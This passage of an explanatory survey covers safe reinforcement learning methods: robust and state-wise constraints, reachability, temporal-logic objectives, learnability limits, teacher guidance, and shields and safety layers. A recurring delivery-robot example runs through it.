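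The gap depends on which policies the designer allows. Suppose the robot chose at random at the start of each episode, with a 48% chance of always asking for a slot and otherwise never asking. It would meet the requirement on average and spend at least 77% of its time on the road. However, as with the mixture policies discussed earlier, the robot would never have its brakes checked in about half of its episodes. Ma and colleagues note that other researchers have proved there is no gap for a different class of policies.

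Training can get stuck even without a gap. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) constructed a problem with two models, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. At a poor starting policy, changing the action improves the objective in the first model and worsens the constraint in the second by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so the learner keeps the poor policy although a clearly better one exists.

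Their algorithm avoids adding the gradients. It guesses a target for the objective, repeatedly improves whichever quantity is furthest over its target or limit, and adjusts the guess by bisection. In tests on random problems with five constraints, it quickly found policies that met every limit, including in settings where the Lagrangian method found none. The paper originally claimed to prove that the algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, but the proof contained an error and the authors have withdrawn the claim. Their 2026 paper shows that the task is NP-hard in general, even with a rectangular set. With several constraints, even deciding whether any policy meets all of them is NP-hard.

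Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, also uses no multiplier. It adapts CRPO, which improves reward while the policy is within its limits and reduces the violation when it is not. In the workshop example, such a learner would raise $x$ when the worst-case workshop share was below 15% and lower it otherwise, settling near 0.39. In a grid world, RRPO stayed within its limits in the worst case, while CRPO, which lacks the robust estimates, could violate them. RRPO's convergence rate matches the best possible rate for problems without uncertainty, but only if the uncertainty set is small enough. For large sets, the hardness result means that a designer should not expect any efficient algorithm to succeed every time.

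### When the reward function is uncertain

The designer may know how the world behaves but not how bad each outcome is. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) takes the worst case over reward functions instead of transition probabilities. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as deliveries and crashes, with unknown weights. Expert demonstrations rule out weights that are inconsistent with the expert's behavior. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the remaining weights.

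Suppose an expert driver always takes the long road. If the expert is maximizing deliveries minus a penalty for crashes, the penalty must be between 78.4 and 994, the range in which the long road is the best choice. The demonstrations do not narrow the penalty further. At 994, the short road is worth −40.2, while the long road is still worth as much as staying put. The long road, unlike the short one, is therefore safe for the robot to choose under any penalty consistent with the demonstrations.

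The same reasoning keeps the robot away from features that the expert never encountered. The demonstrations provide no information about the weights of these features, so the robot plans for the worst case, in which the features are bad. This prevents some accidents but also rules out harmless shortcuts that the expert never tried.

Uncertainty about rewards alone is easier to handle than uncertainty about transitions. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that gradient descent does not get stuck at a poor policy when only the costs are uncertain, as long as an episode can start in any state. This is because the transitions are the same under every candidate cost function, so how often a policy visits each state does not depend on which cost function is correct.

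## Requirements that must hold at every step or over a whole task

Every objective so far, including the robust ones, scores a policy by totals over whole episodes. Many safety rules don't take that form. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. Yu, Ma and colleagues make the same point about a car's distance from other traffic in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A car that stays 50 metres clear for 99 seconds and hits something in the hundredth still averages a distance of 49.5 metres.

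A state-wise constraint applies to every step. With a cost $c$ and a limit $w$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le w \ \text{ at every step of every episode that can occur under } \pi$$

An expected-cost limit above zero cannot express "never collide", because it still allows some collisions. A limit of exactly zero does express it, because nonnegative costs average zero only if collisions have probability zero. But no policy's expected cost can then be below the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier that rises with every violation can never decrease.

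The delivery robot can satisfy a no-crash rule only by staying at the depot. A state-wise rule is more useful for dangers the robot can avoid by driving well.

Suppose the long road has a stop line before a railway crossing, and the robot must not cross the line. Each second, the robot keeps its speed or changes it by 1 metre per second, then moves forward at the new speed. To stop from 3 metres per second, it needs 3 metres, because it travels 2 metres in the first second and 1 metre in the next. If it is moving at 3 metres per second with only 2 metres left, it has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it, so the policy has to start braking earlier.

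### A multiplier for every state

A cost limit can also apply separately in every state. If the delivery robot's 2% crash limit applies wherever the robot is, the robot can't take the short road, because once on that road it has a 5% chance of crashing. The best policy is then to always take the long road, which gives a return of 5.97, compared with 7.15 under the ordinary limit.

A Lagrangian method for such limits needs one multiplier per state. If $v_c^\pi(x)$ is the expected future cost from state $x$, the objective becomes

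$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\lambda(x)\,\bigl(v_c^{\pi}(x)-d\bigr)\bigr]$$

With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, so researchers train a neural network to output $\lambda(x)$ from the state $x$. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the future cost. According to Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, an optimal multiplier of zero means that the state is safe with room to spare, a finite positive one means that it is on the boundary, and an infinite one means that no policy can meet the limit from there. In the stop-line example, the multiplier would be infinite at 3 metres per second with 2 metres left.

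Some methods use the safety critic to choose actions directly. Zhao and colleagues describe Conservative Safety Critics, in which the critic is designed to overestimate future cost and the system samples actions from the policy until it finds one whose estimated cost is below a threshold.

Multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give several reasons in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). The multiplier still lags behind the policy, as a single multiplier does. Raising the network's output at a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states, which makes the policy too cautious there. When the policy then avoids the hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and the network's output at the hazard can fall even though a high multiplier is still needed there.

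The usual gradient update also changes the multipliers by the wrong amount. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter $w$ and outputs $\lambda = e^w$, and the violation times the learning rate is 0.01. An ordinary multiplier update would add 0.01 to $\lambda$. A gradient step on $w$ does nearly the same when $\lambda$ is 1, but when $\lambda$ is 100, it raises $\lambda$ to about 272.

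Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, calculates what each multiplier should be and trains the network to match it, as in ordinary supervised learning. Let $F^\pi(x)$ measure future violations from state $x$, with $F^\pi(x) \le 0$ when the policy is safe from there. The target is

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(x) + \rho\,F^{\pi}(x)\bigr)$$

The policy's objective also includes a squared penalty with weight $\rho$, as in the augmented Lagrangian for a single limit. This penalizes a violation immediately, before the multiplier network has adjusted to it. Whenever the average violation exceeds $1/\rho$, the algorithm raises $\rho$ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

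The paper proves that the multipliers converge to optimal ones and that any policy that training converges to is safe and optimal. The proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly and that, as functions of the policy, return is concave and future violations are convex. But return is not concave in general. The proof that ordinary CMDPs have no duality gap avoids this problem by working with state-action frequencies, but Zhang and colleagues say that this approach is hard to extend to infinitely many multipliers.

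The researchers combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and tested it on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps per run. Averaged over the tasks, it had the best combination of return and cost at the end of training. In the button-pressing tasks, soft actor-critic with a single multiplier had severe violations, while PID control and an ordinary multiplier network produced policies too cautious to do the task well. Replacing ALaM's supervised update with a gradient update made training oscillate more and worsened both return and safety.

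The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As a robot's speed rose, the multipliers grew around an obstacle, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. They fell inside the obstacle, because a faster robot leaves it sooner.

In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the requirement from $F^\pi(x) \le 0$ to $F^\pi(x) \le 0.1$ to keep the policies from becoming too conservative. Their $F$ is the discounted number of future steps in violation, so a state with a 10% chance of one immediate violation meets the relaxed requirement. The relaxation also lets the multipliers fall, which they can't do with a limit of zero because $F$ is never negative.

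### Carrying the worst future violation backwards

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, replaces the sum of future costs with the worst one. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used approaches to hard constraints in safe reinforcement learning. Let $h(s)$ be positive in states that break the rule and zero or negative elsewhere. For the stop line, $h$ can be minus the remaining distance. Yu and colleagues define the safety value of a policy as the largest $h$ that it will ever encounter from state $s$:

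$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = \max\bigl(h(s),\ V_h^\pi(s')\bigr)$$

The equation on the right replaces the usual Bellman equation, with $s'$ as the next state. It takes the larger of the present violation and the worst one to come, where the ordinary equation adds them. If the policy always picks the safest action, the equation becomes

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\Bigl(h(s),\ \min_a V_h^*(s')\Bigr)$$

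The feasible set contains the states where $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, from which some policy can obey the rule forever. The table shows the robot braking from 3 metres per second with 2 metres left.

| Second | Distance left | Speed | $h$ | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot ends up 1 metre past the line, so the maximum makes the initial safety value 1. If the robot started 5 metres from the line, the initial value would be −2, so it could stop with 2 metres to spare. In general, a robot with speed $v$ at distance $g$ from the line has a value of $v(v-1)/2 - g$. Unlike a risk estimate based on counted crashes, this value is informative even if the robot never crosses the line. But the designer has to supply a measure such as distance, while counting crashes only requires knowing whether a crash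 occurred.

Learning the safety value from experience raises a technical problem. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) notes that the equation is not a contraction, so repeated updates may not converge to the right answer. Take a robot parked 5 metres before the line. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation reads $V = \max(-5, V)$, and every number from −5 upwards solves it. Yu and colleagues therefore train on a discounted version:

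$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\bigl(h(s),\ V_h(s')\bigr)$$

For the parked robot, the only solution is now −5. But discounting can make a state where failure is unavoidable look safe. At 10 metres per second the robot needs 45 metres to stop, so with 44 metres left the true safety value is 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the discounted value under full braking is about −0.62, so the learner would put this state in the feasible set. With $\gamma$ = 0.999, the value is 0.84, which has the correct sign.

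A policy that always minimized the safety value would be safe but useless, because it would stop as far from the line as possible. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only at the boundary of the feasible set. Elsewhere the policy can pursue reward. Their method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), therefore has two goals:

- From starting states in the feasible set, it maximizes return subject to $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$.
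- From all other starting states, it minimizes the worst violation.

The feasible set isn't known in advance, so the algorithm trains a multiplier for each state. In states where no policy can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier rises to a preset maximum and training optimizes the policy only for safety. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same division between feasible and infeasible states to learn from a fixed data set.

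Yu and colleagues tested a small drone that had to follow a circular path while staying between two altitudes. Part of the circle lay outside this band, so the drone could not track it perfectly and stay safe. RCRL learned a policy with no violations that tracked the circle closely wherever the band allowed. A method based on a hand-designed safety function also had no violations, but its drone only moved horizontally. Soft actor-critic with an ordinary multiplier or a fixed penalty had higher returns but unacceptable violations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL causes more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

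Measuring only the worst violation gives the policy little guidance on what to do after a violation. Once the robot is 1 metre past the line, its safety value is at least 1 whether it reverses immediately or stays on the tracks. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses the discounted sum of costs, which also depends on the number of violations. Under some assumptions, its formulation guarantees that the policy returns to the feasible set with the least total violation whenever a return is possible.

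RCRL also assumes that the result of each action is not random. If outcomes are random and the rule must hold whatever happens, the delivery robot's feasible set shrinks to the depot. Researchers can instead compute the probability of staying safe, but Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenSafe* that over an infinite horizon this probability is typically zero in every state unless the system can be made safe with probability 1. A robot that keeps making deliveries by the long road has a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a crash, and that chance tends to zero as the number of trips grows. It also tends to zero on the short road, so the infinite-horizon probability can't show which road is safer.

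Jang and colleagues look at how fast the probability shrinks. After many steps $t$, the chance of still being safe is roughly

$$c\,\phi(x)\,\beta^t$$

where $\beta$ depends on the policy and $\phi(x)$ compares the safety of different starting states $x$. If each trip counts as one step, $\beta$ is 0.995 on the long road and 0.95 on the short one. Their method learns $\beta$ and $\phi$ from experience without a model and uses them to constrain the policy. On simulated control tasks, it performed about as well as recent methods in both reward and safety.

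### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

Some rules allow a limited total in every episode, such as at most 20 seconds of driving on the pavement. A limit on the average is too weak for this. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce the total by making the unused allowance part of the state. In the simplest version, the allowance starts at $z_0 = d$ and shrinks with every cost:

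$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_{t+1} \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_{t+1} < 0 \end{cases}$$

The learner receives its normal reward while some allowance remains and a large penalty $n$ once it has exceeded the allowance, with no multiplier. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with its own Bellman equation, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it.

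Including the remaining allowance in the state lets the policy take account of how much it has already used. Suppose a route has two places where the robot can save time by driving on the pavement for 12 seconds, and the allowance is enough for either shortcut but not both. A deterministic policy that sees only the robot's location has to make the same choice at the second shortcut whether or not it took the first. If it also sees the remaining allowance, it can skip the second shortcut when less than 12 seconds remain and take it otherwise. A policy trained with many different allowances can also work with a new limit without retraining.

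Yu and colleagues note that reachability can express the same rule. If $h$ is the negative of the remaining allowance, the safety value is the largest amount by which the policy will exceed the allowance.

Sauté RL aims to satisfy the limit almost surely, meaning with probability one. This makes the objective as pessimistic as a worst-case rule when costs are random. If the second shortcut occasionally takes 25 seconds because of pedestrians, a robot with 20 seconds left must avoid it, however rare the delay is. With a finite penalty $n$, the learner may accept the risk. If the delivery robot has a crash allowance of zero and $n$ is 500, it still takes the long road, because only a penalty above 994 keeps it at the depot. Sootla and colleagues claim only that their formulation comes closer to almost-sure safety.

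### Writing the task in temporal logic

The remaining allowance is a kind of memory, and a task with several stages needs memory too. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave correctly, describes such tasks precisely. It combines statements about the present state with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time:

- $\mathsf{G}\,a$ means that $a$ is always true.
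- $\mathsf{F}\,a$ means that $a$ is eventually true.
- $\mathsf{X}\,a$ means that $a$ is true at the next step.
- $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ means that $a$ stays true until $b$ becomes true, which must happen eventually.

The instruction "deliver the parcel and never crash" becomes

$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{delivered} \ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{crash}$$

An episode either satisfies this formula or violates it, and the objective is to maximize the probability of satisfying it. The learner first needs an automaton, a small machine that reads the events of an episode and keeps track of progress. For this formula, three states are enough:

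| Automaton state | After a delivery | After a crash | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not delivered yet | B | C | A |
| B: delivered, no crash | B | C | B |
| C: crashed | C | C | C |

The automaton starts in A, and B is its accepting state. An episode satisfies the formula if the automaton visits B infinitely often, which here means that it enters B and stays there.

The next step is to combine the automaton with the environment, so that each state is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state, such as (long road, A) or (customer's door, B). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) note in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the best policy for an LTL formula generally depends on history. The automaton state holds the part of that history that matters.

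Finally, the learner needs a reward for acceptance. One scheme ends the episode with probability $1-\zeta$ at each step in an accepting state and gives a reward of 1 when the episode ends this way. If the robot parks safely after its delivery, it stays in B and eventually receives the reward with certainty. The expected reward therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula, which is 0.995 for the long road, 0.95 for the short road and 0 for staying put. The robot chooses the long road even though the reward includes no penalty for crashes. If the formula were only $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{crash}$, the robot would stay at the depot, where the probability of satisfying it is 1.

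A policy can also earn reward even though it violates the formula every time. If the robot spends 10 steps in B and then always crashes on its way home, it still has a 9.6% chance of collecting the reward before the crash when $\zeta$ = 0.99. That chance goes to zero as $\zeta$ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues and Hasanbeig and colleagues both published learning methods for LTL in 2019. According to Yang and colleagues, each of these methods has one or more parameters like $\zeta$, and the learned policy becomes optimal for the original formula only as the parameters approach a limit.

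Some formulas also give good and bad policies the same probability of success. If the robot must keep delivering forever and never crash, that probability is zero for every policy, because endless trips on either road eventually include a crash.

### Why finite experience cannot guarantee "never"

Yang and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of experience. Their standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For any error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must produce a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

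They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. This includes "no crash in the next 100 steps" but not "never crash".

The argument rests on two nearly identical worlds. In each, a robot waits at a junction and can take one of two actions. In the first world, one action leads to a safe parking place with probability $p$, and the other leads to a pit with probability $p$. Otherwise the robot stays at the junction. The second world swaps the two actions. The formula is "never enter the pit". In each world, always taking the safe action satisfies the formula with probability 1, and always taking the other satisfies it with probability 0, because the robot eventually falls in.

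If $N$ attempts all leave the robot at the junction, the learner has no evidence about which world it is in. This happens with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the learner's policy then fails at least half the time in one of the two worlds. To keep the failure probability at or below $\delta$, it needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

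With $\delta$ = 0.1, this is 161 attempts if $p$ = 0.01 and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Because $p$ is unknown to the learner, no finite number of attempts is always enough.

A time limit removes the difficulty, because a transition too rare to show up in the data then has little effect on the probability of failure. If the robot has to avoid the pit for only 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, always taking the wrong action fails with a probability of about 0.01%.

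Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on this kind of problem, with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell. Yang and colleagues also report that Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version of the theorem in the same year.

The theorem leaves several options open:

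- The designer can set a time limit. Yang and colleagues cite specification languages that express such formulas concisely, since plain LTL needs a separate term for each of 100 steps.
- The algorithm can report how good its policy is. A method by Ashok and colleagues returns a policy with an error bound, but the bound can be 1, which says nothing.
- The designer can supply knowledge of the environment. A method by Brázdil and colleagues gives a PAC guarantee if the user states the smallest transition probability. If the owner knew that $p$ was at least 0.001, the bound above would never require more than 1,609 attempts.
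- The designer can change the objective. Yang and colleagues conjecture that relaxed versions of LTL, such as the reward scheme with a fixed $\zeta$, are learnable.

The same limit applies to state-wise rules, because "$h(s) \le 0$ at every step, forever" is an unlearnable LTL formula. RCRL assumes deterministic dynamics, which is a strong form of knowledge about the environment. If every transition has probability 1, a single attempt shows what an action does in a given state.

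### Proofs and zero-violation tests

Several papers report final policies with no violations, but few prove that their method produces them. In Zhao and colleagues' 2023 survey, six of the seven methods that aim for state-wise safety after convergence have no theoretical guarantee. One of the six, the Unrolling Safety Layer, reached zero violations on a variety of difficult benchmarks. A guarantee would require a perfect estimate of future cost, and it is hard to prove that a trained network provides one. The seventh method, RL-CBF, has a guarantee, but it assumes a known model of the main dynamics and a well-calibrated statistical model of the rest.

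Yu and colleagues also prove that RCRL's policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem, but the drone's clean record doesn't follow from this result. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a policy that is safe from every feasible starting state, and learning rates that make the critics adapt fastest and the multipliers slowest. Yu and colleagues say these conditions may be "strict and ideal" and that they had to simplify the algorithm for continuous, high-dimensional problems.

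Camera images make a proof even harder. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, consider the usual CMDP too soft for state-wise rules. They compress images into a small set of numbers and learn a function that should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Training keeps it positive at the expected next state, so the rule again depends on an average. They report significantly fewer violations on Safety Gym but give no formal guarantee, because an image doesn't show the full state.

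As with the delivery robot's test trips, a test without violations supports only an upper bound on their probability, and no number of episodes can show that violations never happen. A tester would need about three million episodes without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at most one in a million per episode.

Fischer and colleagues had far worse results in simulated highway driving. They trained PPO with a state-dependent multiplier and a hand-designed safety function based on distance and approach speed, then ran 1,000 episodes. The car hit something or left the road in 30.8% of episodes in light traffic and 54.0% in dense traffic. A conventional planner that used a model of the car and explicit collision constraints failed more often, in 62.5% and 78.8% of episodes, because it searched only near its previous plan. Using the learned policy to provide the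 planner's starting plan reduced the failure rates to 21.5% and 35.3%.

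## Putting outside knowledge into the learning process

Fischer and colleagues' simulated car crashed less often when the learned policy was combined with a planner that had a model of the car. That model is outside knowledge, which is information that does not come from the learner's own trials. A designer with such knowledge can keep expected return as the objective and supply the knowledge before learning, during learning, or when the system acts.

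### Starting values and demonstrations

García and Fernández describe methods that fill in a learner's first estimates from a teacher's examples or from earlier information about the task. The learner then explores as usual, but it starts in the relevant parts of the task and skips much of the random exploration.

Good starting values make early training safer but may not affect the final policy. Suppose an engineer sets the delivery robot's first estimates to 0 for the short road, 6 for the long road and 1 for staying put. The robot takes the long road from its first trip. But if it explores on 10% of trips and has a learning rate of 0.1, nine exploratory trips on the short road without a crash raise that road's estimate to 6.1. This takes about 270 trips in total, and then the robot switches to the short road. The starting values only delay the switch because the objective still favors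 the short road.

Starting with good policies helped Martín H. and de Lope win a 2009 helicopter competition. They evolved a population of neural networks that included copies of teacher policies that flew without errors. The competition scored only the flights after learning, but García and Fernández argue that starting this way would also reduce crashes during learning on a real helicopter.

Pieter Abbeel, Andrew Ng and colleagues used demonstrations differently in their helicopter work of 2005 and 2010. They learned a model from a finite set of a teacher's flights and derived the policy from it offline, where mistakes do no damage. The weakness of this approach is that the flights may not cover every situation. If the teacher never lets the helicopter tip over, there is no data on how to recover from tipping, so the model has to extrapolate.

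### A teacher during learning

A teacher can also help while the learner practises. In some methods the learner asks for advice, and in others the teacher decides when to step in. According to García and Fernández, the teacher can be a person or a simple controller and doesn't have to be an expert.

García and Fernández's own method, PI-SRL, calls the teacher in unfamiliar states. It stores the states it has already handled and measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one. If the distance is above a threshold, the teacher's safe policy acts. Otherwise, the learner tries small variations on what it did before.

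PI-SRL needs a teacher who is safe in every unfamiliar state and a distance measure that reflects danger. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) object that such a teacher is often unavailable and that ordinary geometric distance can be misleading. For example, a robot 5 metres from the stop line in the previous section can stop in time at 3 metres per second but not at 4, although the two states are close together. In the researchers' test, PI-SRL started slightly better than their own method but hardly improved afterwards because it stayed so cautious.

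### Lessons from earlier tasks

Karimpanal and colleagues take the knowledge from tasks that the learner has already solved in the same surroundings. If bumping into a wall was a bad move on the way to every earlier goal, it is probably a bad move on the way to the next one. For each known task $i$, they measure how much worse an action is than the best one available:

$$w_i(s,a) = \left|\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q_i(s,a')}\right|$$

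They select the actions for which this number is high on average and similar across tasks. They infer each selected action's reward from the old value estimates and use those rewards to train a separate table of values, the prior. When an exploratory action on a new task has a below-average prior value for that state, the learner has a probability $\rho$ of 0.95 of replacing it with a random action whose prior value is average or better.

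The benefit depends on how often the prior recognises an unsafe action. If it does so with probability $C$, and $U$ of the $n$ available actions are unsafe, the chance of an unsafe exploratory action is

$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(nC - U)}{n - U}$$

times what it would be under $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. With four actions, one of them unsafe, a perfect prior reduces the chance to 5% of its former value and a prior with $C$ = 0.9 to about 18%. At $C$ = 0.25 the prior has no effect, and below that it does harm.

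In a grid world with four known tasks, most of the selected actions were moves into obstacles, and the learner had fewer collisions on a fifth task. The old prior was also a useful starting point after the researchers added or removed obstacles, but it was slightly worse than no prior after they shifted most obstacles two cells up and to the right.

However, a safe option can also score low. The delivery robot's long road scores 37% below its short road, just over the 0.35 threshold used in the grid world, so this test would label the safer road undesirable. The learner must also have already solved the earlier tasks for the method to work, and may have crashed many times while solving them.

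### Working through a shield

A shield checks every action before the system carries it out and blocks the ones it classifies as unsafe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, build one from a model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, such as "never reach a collision state". The central quantity is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that is still achievable after an action, assuming the best possible choices from then on. With a lookahead of $h$ steps, it is

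$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} \text{risk}_{h-1}(s',a')$$

where the risk is 1 in any state that breaks the rule, and 0 in every other state once no steps are left.

Suppose that all the danger on the delivery robot's short road comes from a narrow bridge. If the robot crosses immediately, it crashes with probability 0.10, and if it waits for oncoming traffic first, with probability 0.05. The calculation starts at the bridge and works backwards to the fork:

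| Place | Action | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Cross immediately | 0.10 |
| Bridge | Wait, then cross | 0.05 |
| Fork | Short road | 0.05 |
| Fork | Long road | 0.005 |
| Fork | Stay put | 0 |

The formula gives the short road a risk of 5% because it assumes that the robot will wait at the bridge. A shield with a fixed limit of 2% then blocks the short road and permits the other two options. The robot learns as usual between those two and settles on the long road, which returns about 6, while staying put returns 1. From the first day, it crashes on at most 0.5% of its trips, with no penalty in its objective.

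A fixed limit fails in a state where every action is risky, because it blocks them all. Jansen and colleagues therefore compare each action with the safest one and permit it only if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a')$$

At $\delta$ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta$ = 0 it blocks nothing. This rule suits states where some danger is unavoidable. At the fork, where staying put has no risk, any $\delta$ above 0 would block both roads.

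Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behavior from small mazes and left the dots out of the safety model, because dots affect the score but not the danger. For one maze this reduced the number of states from about $10^{50}$ to $10^{12}$. The table shows how often the learner won during its 300 training games.

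| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield's ten-step lookahead was too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%. The researchers also loosened the shield whenever the learner stopped making progress.

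Even with a perfect model, this kind of shield doesn't limit the total risk. Each check assumes the safest behavior afterwards, but the learner may choose any permitted action. Suppose the robot is out with a parcel and can't stay put, and $\delta$ = 0.1. The shield permits the short road at the fork, since 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is the risk of the long road. It then permits an immediate crossing at the bridge. The robot ends up with a 10% risk, 20 times that of the long road, although each check seemed to allow at most ten times the lowest risk.

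### The smallest correction

Blocking works when there are a few separate actions to choose from. If an action is a continuous quantity, such as a speed or a steering angle, the system can change it slightly instead. Gal Dalal and colleagues published a method of this kind, the safety layer, in 2018. It uses a linear model of how the action affects the next cost. If the policy proposes action $a$, the model predicts a next cost of $c + g^\top a$ and the limit is $w$, the closest permitted action is

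$$a^* = a - \max\left(0,\ \frac{c + g^\top a - w}{g^\top g}\right) g$$

For example, suppose the delivery robot's tilt must stay at or below 1. The tilt is now 0.2, each unit of speed adds 0.4, and each unit of turning adds 0.3. The policy proposes a speed of 2 and a turn of 1, which would bring the tilt to 1.3. The layer reduces the speed to 1.52 and the turn to 0.64, which brings the tilt to exactly 1.

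The correction is only as good as the linear model, and it looks just one step ahead. When the robot is already too close to a stop line to brake in time, no small correction helps. A control barrier function deals with this by measuring how much room for safe action is left. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system can still stay safe, and every action has to satisfy

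$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The margin can shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step, so it never becomes negative.

For the stop line, a suitable $h$ is the distance left minus the distance the robot needs to stop. At 3 metres per second with 10 metres left, the robot needs 3 metres to stop, so $h$ = 7. Braking keeps $h$ at 7, holding the speed lowers it to 4, and accelerating lowers it to 0. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, $h$ may not fall below 3.5. If the policy outputs acceleration, the smallest correction is to hold the speed.

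Using only the distance to the line as $h$ would not work. At 5 metres per second with 10 metres left, that rule would let the robot hold its speed, and one second later even full braking would not satisfy the rule. Someone has to find a function that also accounts for braking. The guarantee fails if the road is wet and the brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

### Giving the shield a risk budget

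*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that the shield of Jansen and colleagues has no formal guarantee and can violate safety in practice. The paper's own shield limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to a chosen $p$, but it still needs the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety.

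The method adds a number to each state, the safety level, which is the largest failure probability still allowed from there. The level starts at $p$. With every action, the learner also chooses levels for the possible next states. The average of these levels, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current level, and no level may be below the lowest risk achievable from its state. *Sauté RL* also adds an allowance to the state, but that allowance only shrinks as costs occur, while here the learner decides how to divide it among the possible next states.

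This recovers the delivery robot's best policy for a 2% crash limit. The robot starts with a level of 0.02. The short road needs a level of at least 0.05 and the long road at least 0.005, so the average stays at 0.02 if the robot takes the short road one time in three. A shield that blocks every action with a crash risk above 2% would restrict the robot to the long road and lower its expected return from 7.15 to 5.97.

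Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that uses only the current state and level stays within $p$, both during and after training. The calculation must never underestimate the lowest achievable risk, so they use versions of value iteration that give an upper bound on it. Ordinary value iteration approaches the risk from below, so stopping it early would make the shield too permissive. With a tighter upper bound, the learner can get closer to the best safe return.

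None of this helps if the probabilities are wrong. If ice raised the long road's crash probability to 3%, the robot's shielded policy would crash on 3.7% of trips.

### Shields without a complete model

To forbid failure entirely, a designer needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) applies this to robots that cannot observe their full state. The shield tracks every state the robot might be in and permits an action only if the robot can still avoid failure whichever of these states is the true one. Omitting a possible transition from the model can break the guarantee, but if the rule only forbids bad states, including a transition that never happens just adds some unnecessary caution. Like any rule that allows no chance of a crash, such a shield would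 keep the delivery robot at the depot.

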